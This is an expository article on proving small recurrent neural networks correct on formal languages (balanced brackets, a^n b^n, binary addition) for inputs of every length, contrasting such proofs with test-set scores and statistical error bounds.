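# Proving a neural network correct for inputs of every length

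## Correctness at every length, and what a test set can show

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, so the same weights can process inputs of any length. A test set, however large, contains only finitely many of those inputs. For some small networks, researchers have proved that the output is correct for every possible input. These proofs concern tasks with exact rules, such as checking that brackets balance or adding two binary numbers, because a proof of correctness requires an exact definition of the correct output.

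A perfect test score doesn't prove that a network is correct on longer inputs. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten very small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a widely used type of recurrent network with a separate memory cell) on 10,000 strings of balanced brackets, each 2 to 50 symbols long. All ten scored 100 percent on 5,000 new strings of the same lengths. On 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the average was still 100 percent after rounding, and the lowest score was 99.8. But on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols, none of the LSTMs got any right. They made their first mistake, on average, at about the 917th symbol.

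In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) also reached 100 percent on balanced brackets, with a network found by evolutionary search and tested on 50,000 strings. The network was small enough to work through by hand. They proved that in balanced strings of any length, it gives zero probability to a closing bracket when no bracket is open, and to the end of the string when one is. The two kinds of network have the same score on strings of moderate length, but only the proof covers strings of 1,000 symbols or a billion.

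### Strings, languages and networks

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A formal language is a set of strings, usually an infinite one defined by a short, exact rule. The language a^n b^n consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Dyck-1 consists of the balanced strings over one kind of bracket. A string is balanced if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and no closing bracket comes before its partner. The strings (()) and () are in Dyck-1, but )( is not, because its closing bracket comes first.

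The working of a recurrent network fits in one line:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, coded as numbers, and h_t is the hidden state, the numbers the network keeps between steps as its only memory of the input so far. The function f is the same at every step, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) set out the simplest version. In it, f multiplies the old hidden state by one matrix and the new symbol by another, adds the results and a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An output layer turns the hidden state into an answer, for instance through a weighted sum that equals 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". An LSTM has a more elaborate f but follows the same scheme.

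Both a^n b^n and Dyck-1 require counting. A counter in a network is a part of the hidden state that goes up and down by fixed amounts and that the network can compare with zero. Whether a network with a counter is correct depends on the specification, which states exactly what the network should output for each input. There can be several specifications for the same language.

### Three ways of posing the task

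In recognition, the network reads a whole string and then accepts or rejects it. Classical formal language theory is about machines of this sort.

In next-symbol prediction, the network reads only strings that belong to the language. After each prefix (each initial part of the string), it has to indicate which symbols could come next in some valid string and whether the string could stop there. For a^n b^n, after aa the next symbol may be a or b and the string may not stop; after aab the next symbol must be b; after aabb the string must stop. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) gives a formal version in which an example counts as right only if the network gets every one of these yes-or-no labels right. A string of 100 symbols over a two-letter alphabet has 303 such labels. Language modeling is a similar task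 in which the network outputs a probability for each next symbol.

The remaining option is to have the network compute something from its input, such as the digits of a sum.

A result for one of these tasks need not hold for another. In next-symbol prediction, all the strings are valid, so every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. El-Naggar and colleagues point out that their setup therefore cannot test acceptance of the full Dyck-1 language. A network that only tracks the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets makes no mistakes on such data. The same network would accept )( if it were used as a recognizer that accepts whenever the final difference is zero. One can turn a perfect predictor into a recognizer by adding an external rule that permanently rejects a string as soon as a symbol arrives that the predictor had ruled out. But the rule requires a memory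 of past violations, which a network that is correct as a predictor may not have.

Transformers attend directly to all earlier positions instead of carrying a hidden state. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows which theorems about transformers that classify whole strings still hold when transformers predict the next symbol. In one idealized design, each attention step selects exactly one position, the rightmost if there is a tie. With yes-or-no outputs, this design is equally expressive as a classifier and as a predictor, so the known result that it cannot recognize parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) also limits it as a predictor. If ties go to the leftmost position instead, or if attention is the ordinary weighted average computed at fixed precision, predictors can express strictly more than classifiers.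 When the outputs are numerical weights, classifiers and predictors can each express weightings of strings that the other cannot.

Experimental results can also differ when a task is posed differently. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained recognizers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500. Several of their tasks were recognition versions of problems that Delétang and colleagues had earlier posed as functions from strings to strings. One was Even Pairs, which amounts to deciding whether a binary string begins and ends with the same symbol. In the earlier study, transformers did poorly on it and recurrent networks did very well. As recognizers, transformers averaged 99 percent, LSTMs 83 percent and simple recurrent networks 60 percent. Another was Cycle Navigation, which involves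 following moves around a ring of five positions. Recurrent networks in the earlier study named the final position perfectly, but recurrent networks trained as recognizers never scored above 93 percent, and they had difficulty with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Butoi and colleagues also used dropout, more layers and a different activation function, so the change of task may not explain all of these differences, but they are still a reason to check which version of a task a reported score is for.

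Prediction also needs its own accuracy measure, because many steps have no single right answer. In a^n b^n, for example, either a or b can follow aaa. Lan and colleagues therefore use deterministic accuracy, the share of correct predictions at steps where only one next symbol is possible. In a^n b^n these are the initial a, every b after the first, and the end marker, which make up n + 1 of the 2n + 1 predictions.

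Deterministic accuracy can be high on long strings even if a network cannot count. Lan and colleagues tested on about a thousand consecutive values of n, running past 1,000. A network that predicted b forever after seeing the first b would miss only the end marker in each string and score 99.8 percent. The best conventionally trained network in their comparison also scored 99.8 percent. This score is no evidence that the network could count, though it does not prove that the network failed in this way. Deterministic accuracy is useless for Dyck-1, because another bracket can always open, so Lan and colleagues instead report the share of steps at which the network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.005. El-Naggar and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting a string as correct only if every step in it is correct.

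### Induction over the length of the string

A proof for all lengths usually works by induction, and a toy network is enough to show the method. Its hidden state is one number, h, that starts at 0. The network adds 1 to h when it reads an a and subtracts 1 when it reads a b.

The proof needs an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the toy network, the invariant is that h equals the number of a's read so far minus the number of b's.

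*Base case.* Before the first symbol both numbers are 0, and h is 0.

*Step.* Suppose the statement holds after t symbols. If the next symbol is an a, the number of a's rises by 1 and so does h. If it is a b, the number of b's rises by 1 and h falls by 1. Either way the statement holds after t + 1 symbols.

The statement is therefore true at length 0, hence at length 1, and so on for every length. Checking one starting value and two cases is enough to cover infinitely many strings. This works because f is the same at every step and h contains everything the network retains from the past.

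By the invariant, in a string a^n b^n, h is k after the k-th a and n − k after the k-th b. After a b, h is therefore 0 only at the end of the string. So an output layer is correct for every n if it signals the end exactly when the last symbol was a b and h is 0.

However, the toy network does not correctly recognize a^n b^n if it accepts whenever h ends at 0. By the invariant, it then accepts exactly the strings with equally many a's and b's, including ba and abba. The network can recognize Dyck-1, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, if it also tracks a second number d, which starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 if h ever drops below 0. The invariant then includes the clause that d is 1 exactly when some prefix so far contained more closing brackets than opening ones. This clause holds for the empty string, and each step preserves it because the new d is 1 exactly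 when the old d was 1 or the new h is negative. A network that accepts exactly when h and d are both 0 therefore accepts every valid Dyck-1 string and rejects every invalid one, at every length.

Attempting such a proof can also expose a fault that tests miss. Suppose training had produced a decrement of 1.001 instead of 1, and the output layer treats h as zero when its absolute value is below one half. The proof's step for b fails, because h now equals the number of a's minus 1.001 times the number of b's. After n of each, h is −0.001n, so the network handles a^n b^n correctly up to n = 499, which is 998 symbols, and fails at every n from 500 on. It would pass every test on such strings of up to 100 symbols. The trained LSTMs of El-Naggar and colleagues behaved similarly. On a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of them failed shortly before the end, which indicates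 that their decrements were consistently a little larger than their increments.

Testing on longer strings can't rule out failure at lengths beyond the test. In *Counting in Language with RNNs*, Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018) trained LSTMs on a^n b^n with n from 1 to 10 only. Of 20 training runs of one variant, two produced networks that had not failed by n = 100,100, about ten thousand times the training length. The researchers stopped there because longer strings took too much computation. They concluded that such a network had solved the language, and they may well be right, but a toy counter that subtracts 1.000001 instead of 1 for each b would pass the same test and fail at n = 500,000.

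### What a test without errors establishes

Testing can give a statistical bound on a network's error rate. Suppose a network errs on a fraction p of the strings that some random source produces. The chance that N independent draws from the source contain no error is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). Setting this upper bound equal to 5 percent gives p = ln 20 / N, or just under 3/N. So if a network makes no errors in N draws, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the general form, ln(1/δ)/N at confidence 1 − δ.

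The bound is 0.3 percent for N = 1,000 and 0.03 percent for N = 10,000. Lowering it to one error in a million takes about three million tests. Confidence of 95 percent means that a network with an error rate above the bound would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all N randomly drawn tests.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that the risk was zero. A cruder method can lead to the same mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, uses for large samples a margin proportional to the square root of the observed error rate divided by the number of tests. This margin is zero when the tests find no errors. Langford warns against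 intervals of this type, since an interval should still allow for a nonzero error rate after a perfect score on a finite test.

The bound holds only if the test strings are drawn independently, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in the framework, and were not used to choose the network. Lan and colleagues chose the network they report for each task by its performance on the test set, so the 3/N rule would not strictly apply to their scores even if the strings were random draws. This does not affect their proofs, because a theorem about a particular set of weights holds however the weights were chosen.

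The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the test strings, which is its main limitation for questions of length. Lan and colleagues drew n for their training strings from a geometric distribution, in which n exceeds any given k with probability 0.7^k. The largest n among 500 training strings was 22. Under this distribution, n exceeds 50 about twice in a hundred million draws. A network that is correct for every n up to 50 and wrong for every larger n would almost certainly pass a test of 10,000 such draws. The statistical conclusion would still be true, because the network's error rate on that distribution is far below 0.03 percent. For a^n b^n, Lan and colleagues sensibly tested every n in a range of about a thousand values instead of sampling, which shows whether the network is correct for those values but not for larger ones.

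Choosing a distribution with longer strings does not remove the problem. The probabilities of all lengths must add up to 1, so every distribution has a length beyond which fewer than one string in a million falls. A network that is correct up to that length and wrong on every longer string would pass a test of 10,000 random strings without an error about 99 times in 100.

El-Naggar and colleagues tested LSTMs on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. For a network that made no errors on them, the rule gives an error rate below 0.06 percent on strings of that sort, provided the strings can be treated as independent draws. At 1,000 symbols, the observed error rate was 100 percent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a partial remedy for mismatched distributions, in which testers sort the inputs into classes and re-weight the test results by how often each class should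 occur in use. This helps if the test set has too few long strings, but not if it has none, because there are then no results for long strings to re-weight.

### What a proof rests on

A proof of correctness depends on the specification, the mathematical model of the network, the arithmetic assumed, and the soundness of the proof itself, but not on a distribution of inputs.

Whether a network is correct depends on the specification. Lan and colleagues prove that their bracket network correctly identifies which symbols are impossible at each point, for inputs of every length. The strings in their data came from a random grammar that opens a new bracket with a constant probability of 0.3, but the network's probability falls as more brackets stand open, from one third with one open bracket to one ninth with ten. Under a specification that required the correct probabilities, the same network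 would be wrong, and its error would grow with nesting depth. Lan and colleagues mention the discrepancy and note that deep nesting is very rare in their data. A specification can also include a tolerance, as in their theorem for an evolved a^n b^n network, which allows each probability an error of less than one in a million.

The proof is about a model of the network, and the program that runs on a machine may compute a slightly different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) raises this objection to neural network verification in general. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) - 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 - 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Different hardware and software may add in different orders. According to the paper, an attacker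 could exploit this by building a network that behaves well in the verified model and badly in one specific deployment environment. Verifying with full precision does not help unless the deployed network also runs at full precision.

Rounding is a separate problem for counters. Most of the proofs assume exact arithmetic on real or rational numbers, with no rounding. The induction step for the toy network relies on this because h + 1 must be exactly one more than h, however large h is. If h is stored in a fixed number of bits, this fails once h is large enough.

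Finally, the argument itself can be wrong. For example, in a 2023 workshop paper in the same field, Bhattamishra and colleagues argued that learning from next-symbol labels is feasible in polynomial time. They later found the claim incorrect, and their 2025 paper proves that the problem is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. In a proof about a specific network, the likely mistakes are smaller, such as a weight copied wrongly from the trained file or a forgotten case at the first symbol. Ordinary testing is good at catching these. If the theorem covers every string, a single wrong output means that either the proof contains a mistake or the running program does not match the proof's assumptions.

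## Evolved counting networks and their proofs

The evolved bracket network of the previous section came from a search that favours networks with short descriptions and accurate predictions. Lan and colleagues ran this search on eight tasks and proved theorems about six of the resulting networks. Five of the six count symbols, and the other, covered in the next section, adds binary numbers. Each theorem covers inputs of every length, but some theorems are much stronger than others.

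### The objective and the search

Ordinary training minimizes the prediction error on the training data. Lan and colleagues minimized the sum of two lengths, both in bits:

|G| + |D:G|

Here |G| is the length of a binary description of the network, and |D:G| is the length of the training data when encoded using the network's predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability p takes −log2 p bits, so a symbol predicted with certainty takes no bits and one given probability 1/2 takes one bit. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to minimize the sum of the two lengths. A network that memorized its training strings would have a small |D:G|, but the memorized details would make |G| large.

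The description lists every unit with its activation function, its outgoing connections and its bias (a constant input). The identity function adds no bits, squaring adds 2, and ReLU, the sigmoid and the floor function (rounding down) add 4 each. The unit step, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, adds 8. Every weight is a signed fraction. The code for a whole number is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so a decoder can tell where the number ends. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), which applies the same objective to LSTMs, encodes the weight 2/5 in 13 bits: 1 for the plus sign, 11010 for the 2 and 1110101 for the 5.

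Under this code, a precise weight takes many bits, whatever its size. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares 0.1, which is 1/10, with 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. By the rule above, 1/10 takes 13 bits and 1117/50,000 takes 57. But the usual penalties on weights, L1 (the sum of their absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares), are lower for 0.02234. Preferring simple fractions also helps with proofs, because a person can calculate with them exactly.

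Gradient descent can't minimize |G|, which changes in jumps, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It kept 250 separate populations (islands) of 500 networks each and ran for 25,000 generations. At each step it drew two networks at random from an island and replaced the worse-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could add or remove a unit, a connection or a bias, change the numerator, denominator or sign of a weight, or swap an activation function. Occasionally a few networks moved between islands. The networks started without hidden units (units between input and output), so extra units survived only if they shortened the encoding of the data by more than they lengthened the encoding of the network. Because the algorithm needs no gradients, the networks could also use step and floor functions, which are useful for exact counting.

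Most of the counting tasks had two training sets, one of 100 strings and one of 500. Lan and colleagues ran each task three times with different random seeds.

### The network for a^n b^n

The network evolved from 500 strings has a single hidden unit. It reads a marker, #, before the first letter and must predict the same marker at the end. Its three output units correspond to a, b and #. To turn the outputs into probabilities, one replaces negative values with 0 and then divides each output by the sum of all three. If that sum is 0, each symbol gets a probability of 1/3.

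Unit 6, the hidden unit, is the counter. Its connection to itself preserves its value from one step to the next. Each a contributes +2, and the bias contributes −1 at every step, so the counter rises by 1 for an a and falls by 1 for a b. The output for a (unit 4) is 7/3 if the last symbol was # or a, and −2/3 if it was b. The output for b (unit 5) is 1 while the counter is positive and 0 when the counter is 0. The output for # (unit 3) is always σ(−15) ≈ 3.06 × 10^-7, where σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

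| Symbol just read | Unit 6 (counter) | Unit 4 (a) | Unit 5 (b) | Unit 3 (#) | Probabilities of a, b, # |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial # | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | σ(−15) | about 1, 0, about 0 |
| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | about 0.7, about 0.3, about 0 |
| k-th b, k < n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | 0, about 1, about 0 |
| n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | σ(−15) | 0, 0, 1 |

After an a, the outputs are 7/3 for a, 1 for b and a tiny constant, σ(−15), for #. They sum to about 10/3, so a gets a probability of about 0.7 and b about 0.3. This matches the data source, which adds another a with probability 0.7. After a b that is not the last, the output for a is negative and counts as 0, so b gets almost all the probability. After the last b, the outputs for a and b are both zero or less. The constant is then the only positive output, and dividing it by itself gives # a probability of exactly 1. If the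 constant had been 0, the rule for all-zero outputs would have given each symbol 1/3.

The proof that the table holds for every n is by induction on the counter. The counter is 0 after the initial #. The bias is already active at that step, so something has to cancel it, such as an input from # or a cut-off at zero. The proof works with either, because the count never falls below zero in a legal string. The counter then rises and falls exactly like the toy counter of the previous section, so the same induction shows that it is k after the k-th a and n − k after the k-th b. Within a legal string, it is therefore positive after every a and every b except the last b, where it is 0. The other columns follow from the rules for the output units.

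Lan and colleagues prove that the network gives the correct probability for each symbol of every string in the language, to within 10^-6. The error comes entirely from σ(−15). It is largest during the b's, where the network gives # a probability of σ(−15)/(1 + σ(−15)), or about 3 × 10^-7.

Producing exact probabilities is a stronger property than counting correctly. The network evolved from only 100 strings also had perfect deterministic accuracy on the test set, but its cross-entropy (the average number of bits per symbol) was 0.294, against an optimum of 0.258. This is close to the score of a network that counts perfectly but assigns a probability of 2/3 instead of 0.7 to another "a". The MDL objective could account for such a choice. A ratio of 2 to 1 needs the number 2 where 0.7 needs 7/3, which saves 4 bits under the rule above. The less accurate probability adds on average about 1.2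 bits to the encoding of 100 strings and about 6 bits to that of 500, so the simpler weight gives a shorter total description only for the smaller set. A theorem about exact probabilities would be false for the network evolved from 100 strings, even if it never miscounts.

### Strings outside the language

The table covers only legal strings, but it also determines how the network treats illegal ones. Every illegal string has a first symbol that no legal string could have at that point. The symbols before it begin some legal string, so the table gives the network's exact state there. In aabba, the first illegal symbol is the final a. After aabb the output for a is −2/3, so this a has probability 0. A string's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so aabba has probability 0 too. What the counter does after the first illegal symbol therefore doesn't matter.

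The exception is a string that stops too early. After aab the string should continue with b, but # still has a probability of about 3 × 10^-7. The network gives the illegal string aab a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 × 3.06 × 10^-7, or about 6 × 10^-8. It also gives a nonzero probability to the empty string and to every string with some a's followed by fewer b's. Lan and colleagues describe the network as giving zero probability to irrelevant symbols, but for # this is true only up to the margin in their theorem. Using the network as a recognizer requires a threshold below which a probability counts as zero.

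The threshold has to apply to each symbol separately. Each additional a multiplies a string's probability by 0.7, so the network assigns the legal string with 50 a's and 50 b's a probability of about 8 × 10^-9, lower than that of the illegal string aab. But it assigns every legal symbol a probability of at least about 0.3 and every illegal symbol at most about 3 × 10^-7. A cut-off of 0.005 per symbol, for example, therefore classifies every string correctly, whatever its length.

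### The theorems for three related languages

For a^n b^n c^n, the theorem has the same form and the same margin of 10^-6. The network has two counters. Unit 8 starts at 1, falls by 1 for each a and rises by 1 for each b, so it is back at 1 when the numbers of a's and b's match. Unit 9 starts at −1/3, falls by 1/3 for each a or b and rises by 2/3 for each c, so it returns to −1/3 after n of each symbol. The constant σ(−15) is now the output for c, so c gets all the probability whenever the other outputs are zero or less. The leftover probability therefore goes to a c that comes too early, or to one c too many. A string with such a c continues after this first illegal symbol into states that the proof does not cover, so a recognizer has to reject the string permanently at that symbol.

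The network for a^n b^(2n) works like the one for a^n b^n, except that its counter rises by 2 for each a. The theorem again guarantees that the network's probability for every symbol is within 10^-6 of the correct value.

The language a^n b^m c^(n+m) amounts to addition in tally marks, with n a's and m b's followed by as many c's as there were letters before. The evolved network uses a single counter for both n and m. The counter falls for each a or b and rises for each c, so it returns to its starting value after the last c. The outputs enforce the order of the letters, since a has a positive output only after # or a, and b only after a or b.

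The theorem for this network is weaker. It allows an error of up to 0.2 in each probability, and up to 10^-4 where the true probability is 0 or 1. The margin of 0.2 is far looser than necessary for the values that Lan and colleagues list. After an a, the outputs for a and b are 11^2 and 7^2, which gives a probability of 121/170, or 0.71, for another a. After a b, the probability of another b is 0.69. Both should be 0.7, so the errors are about 0.01.

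The theorem's margin of 10^-4 is too tight. At the first step, the output for a is 31^2 = 961, but the output for # is 7/2 because the counter is at its starting value, so a has a probability of 0.996 instead of 1. After the last c, the output for # is again 7/2 and the output for c is still its constant σ(−4), about 0.018, so # has a probability of 0.995. With a margin of 0.006, the theorem would be true at every length. The difference matters for a recognizer, because a cut-off of 0.005 would accept one extra c at the end of a string, where c has a probability of 0.0051.

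### Which symbols are impossible: the Dyck-1 theorem

The theorem for balanced brackets proves only that the network assigns zero probability to a closing bracket when no bracket is open, and to the end marker when a bracket is still open.

Let o be the number of open brackets. The hidden unit holds 1 − o, because it is 1 after the initial marker, each opening bracket lowers it by 1 and each closing bracket raises it by 1. (The printed proof swaps these two signs.) The output is always 1/2 for an opening bracket, floor((2 + o)/3) for a closing bracket and 1 − o for the end marker. When o = 0, these outputs are 1/2, 0 and 1, so the probabilities are 1/3, 0 and 2/3. When o is 1 or more, the end marker's output is zero or negative, so its probability is 0, which completes the proof.

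For strings with o > 0 open brackets, Lan and colleagues also give the probability of another opening bracket as 3/(7 + 2o), but this formula leaves out the floor function. With two open brackets, floor(4/3) is 1, so the probability is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3, whereas the formula gives 3/11. The correct expression is 1/(1 + 2 floor((2 + o)/3)), which agrees with the printed one only when o is 1, 4, 7, and so on. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which depends only on which outputs are zero or negative.

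The Dyck-1 network is better than the a^n b^n network in one respect. It gives every illegal symbol a probability of exactly 0 and every legal symbol a positive probability, so in exact arithmetic it separates balanced strings from unbalanced ones without a threshold. But its probabilities for legal symbols are wrong, as the previous section explained, and with enough nesting this affects even the measure used in the tests. In one place, Lan and colleagues define categorical accuracy as requiring a probability of at least 0.005 for every legal symbol. With 298 open brackets, the network gives another opening bracket a probability of 1/201, just below this limit. A string with 299 nested brackets would therefore count as an error under this definition, although the theorem holds for it. Random tests would not find this error, because the grammar that generated the data reaches this depth in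 only about one string in 10^110.

The falling probabilities are specific to this network. Abudy and colleagues later searched with the MDL objective and found a different Dyck-1 network, whose probabilities they report match the grammar's. They count a network as correct if its whole output distribution matches the true one, and they checked this by comparing cross-entropy with the theoretical optimum on all balanced strings of up to 10 symbols.

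### Test scores with and without a theorem

For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and Elman networks (the simplest standard recurrent networks). They tried 84 configurations per task, each with three random seeds. Each standard network shown below is the best one for its task. The scores are percentages, measuring categorical accuracy for the two bracket languages and deterministic accuracy for the rest.

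| Language | Evolved, 100 strings | Evolved, 500 strings | Standard, 500 strings | Theorem about the evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | probabilities within 10^-6 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | probabilities within 10^-6 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | 68.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | none |
| a^n b^(2n) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | probabilities within 10^-6 |
| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.9 | probabilities within 0.2 |
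| Dyck-1 | 69.9 | 100.0 | 10.8 | impossible symbols have probability 0 |
| Dyck-2 (20,000 strings) | – | 99.3 | 89.0 | none |

The standard score of 99.8 percent on a^n b^n is not evidence of counting, and a later experiment suggests that standard networks fail at the end marker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) trained an evolved network, an LSTM and two networks with external memory on 100 strings with n up to 20, then tested them on the next 10,000 values of n. All four passed with a tolerance of 0.5 percent, but only the evolved network passed when every predictable symbol had to be right.

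The two evolved networks without a theorem both made errors on the test set, so neither could be proved correct. Lan and colleagues attribute both failures to the search. The language a^n b^n c^n d^n needs more input and output units than the others, which gives the algorithm more mutations to try at each step. Dyck-2 has two kinds of brackets, and the network must track which kind opened most recently, so it needs a stack (a last-in, first-out memory) and not only a counter. Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand, storing the whole stack as one integer in base 3. Its total description length, including the data, was 147,804 bits, against 148,497 for the best network the search had found. The hand-built network therefore scored better on the objective, but the search did not find it or an equally good one.

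### How much the objective contributes

The evolved networks differ from the standard ones in their objective, activation functions and search method. To isolate the effect of the objective, Lan and colleagues reran the a^n b^n search with other objectives and changed nothing else. The cross-entropies are in bits per symbol.

| Quantity minimized | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy | Hidden units | Connections |
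|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network length only | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Data length only | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| Data length and L1 | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| Data length and L2 | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| Data length and network length (MDL) | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

With network length alone, the search ended with an empty network that gives each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3, for a cross-entropy of log2 3 bits per symbol. The three objectives without |G| fitted the training strings better than the MDL objective but the test strings much worse. An infinite cross-entropy means that the network gave probability 0 to a symbol that occurred. So the search method and activation functions were not enough on their own to produce a correct network. However, the comparison used only one language, which was an easy one.

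Abudy and colleagues extended it to six languages and put a correct network into the starting population, so the search only had to keep it. On a^n b^n, the MDL search ended with a 139-bit network, the same length as the correct one, and a test cross-entropy 0.1 percent above the optimum. The excess was 11.4 percent with L2 and 13 percent with no penalty except a cap on network size. L1 did nearly as well as MDL on this language, at 0.2 percent, but on Dyck-1 its excess was 7.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for MDL.

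Abudy and colleagues' Dyck-2 result shows that an incorrect network can score better than a correct one under the MDL objective. The search began with a correct network of 579 bits and ended with one of 327 bits whose test cross-entropy was 2 percent above the optimum. The smaller network saved 252 bits and added fewer than 9 to the encoding of the training data. The cases in which the two networks differ are rare, and the 500 training strings apparently contained too few of them to offset the saving. Abudy and colleagues present this as compression with a near-optimal fit, which is fair if the aim is a good approximation, but a proof for all lengths needs a network that is exactly right. Unlike in the 2022 experiment, a failed search cannot explain the result, because the search started from the correct network.

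### One saved network at a time

Each of these theorems applies to one particular set of weights, so it no longer holds once further training changes them. The code that Lan and colleagues published saves the evolved networks as files and can convert them to PyTorch, a standard software library, for such training. Abudy and colleagues took correct networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and Dyck-1 that were suitable for gradient descent, and continued training them with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. Test performance got worse in all nine cases, though often only slightly.

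We also can't infer from a theorem about one network what the next run will produce. When Lan and colleagues picked the run with the best training score instead of the best test score, they got a network with 97.6 percent accuracy for a^n b^n c^n with 500 strings, even though the method and task were the same as for the network with the theorem. In the 2023 experiment, they allowed only the identity, ReLU and tanh as activation functions, and the search no longer solved a^n b^n c^n. It did find a new a^n b^n network, again with one hidden unit, which made no errors up to n = 35,000, where they stopped because the tests took too long. They give no proof for this network, and the 2022 theorem doesn't apply to it because the weights and activation functions are different.

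The method of proof also depends on a network small enough to read. The a^n b^n proof works because a legal string passes through only four phases, and in each phase every unit has a simple formula that a person can derive from a few fractions. Small size alone does not make such a proof possible, since the best standard network for a^n b^n had only two hidden units but made errors on the test set.

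## Adding binary numbers of any length

The evolved adder of Lan and colleagues needs much less memory than their counting networks. A counter has to store larger numbers as strings get longer, while the adder works digit by digit and only has to store the carry. Other kinds of networks have also learned to add, some with perfect test scores on numbers thousands of digits long. One well-known network had a systematic fault despite similar scores.

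### The evolved adder

At each step, the network reads one binary digit from each number, starting with the least significant pair, and outputs one digit of the sum. It has two inputs and three other units. Let n_i and m_i be the two digits at step i, and let c_(i−1) be the carry from the previous step, which is 0 at the start.

Unit 4 adds the digits and the old carry: s_i = n_i + m_i + c_(i−1)

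Unit 3 halves this sum and rounds down, which gives the new carry: c_i = floor(s_i / 2)

Unit 2, the output, subtracts what the network carries over: d_i = s_i − 2c_i

The sum s_i can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The carry is then 0, 0, 1 or 1, and the output is 0, 1, 0 or 1. Adding 13 (1101 in binary) and 7 (0111) takes five steps:

| Step | Digit of 13 | Digit of 7 | Old carry | Unit 4 | Unit 3 (new carry) | Unit 2 (output) |
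|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Read from bottom to top, the outputs are 10100, which is 20. The input at the fifth step is a pair of zeros, which lets the network output the last carry.

Lan and colleagues prove by induction that unit 3 always holds the correct carry. One equation contains the whole argument. Let N_i, M_i and D_i be the numbers formed by the first i digits of the two inputs and of the output. The invariant is

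N_i + M_i = D_i + 2^i c_i, with c_i equal to 0 or 1.

At i = 0 every term is 0, so the equation holds. The next pair of digits adds 2^i (n_(i+1) + m_(i+1)) to the left side, and adding the same amount to the right side gives D_i + 2^i s_(i+1). Since s_(i+1) = d_(i+1) + 2c_(i+1), this equals D_i + 2^i d_(i+1) + 2^(i+1) c_(i+1). The first two terms make up D_(i+1), so the equation holds at i + 1. The new carry is 0 or 1 because s_(i+1) is at most 3. After the final pair of zeros the carry is 0, so D is the sum.

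The units only hold 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the only fractions that arise before rounding down are 1/2 and 3/2. Floating-point formats store all of these values exactly, so the theorem also holds when the network runs on an ordinary computer, however long the numbers are. The network can add more than two numbers if each extra number gets an input connected to unit 4. With k numbers, the carry can reach k − 1, and the same proof works.

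The evolutionary search found this network from 400 training pairs of numbers up to 20. It made no errors on 62,500 test pairs. A second network, evolved from only 100 pairs, also had a perfect score. The best conventionally trained recurrent network reached 79.4 percent, and Lan and colleagues conclude that it had learned a way of adding that does not work in general. However, the largest test numbers were around 270, which is nine binary digits, so even the 62,500 pairs do not test addition of numbers with ten binary digits or more.

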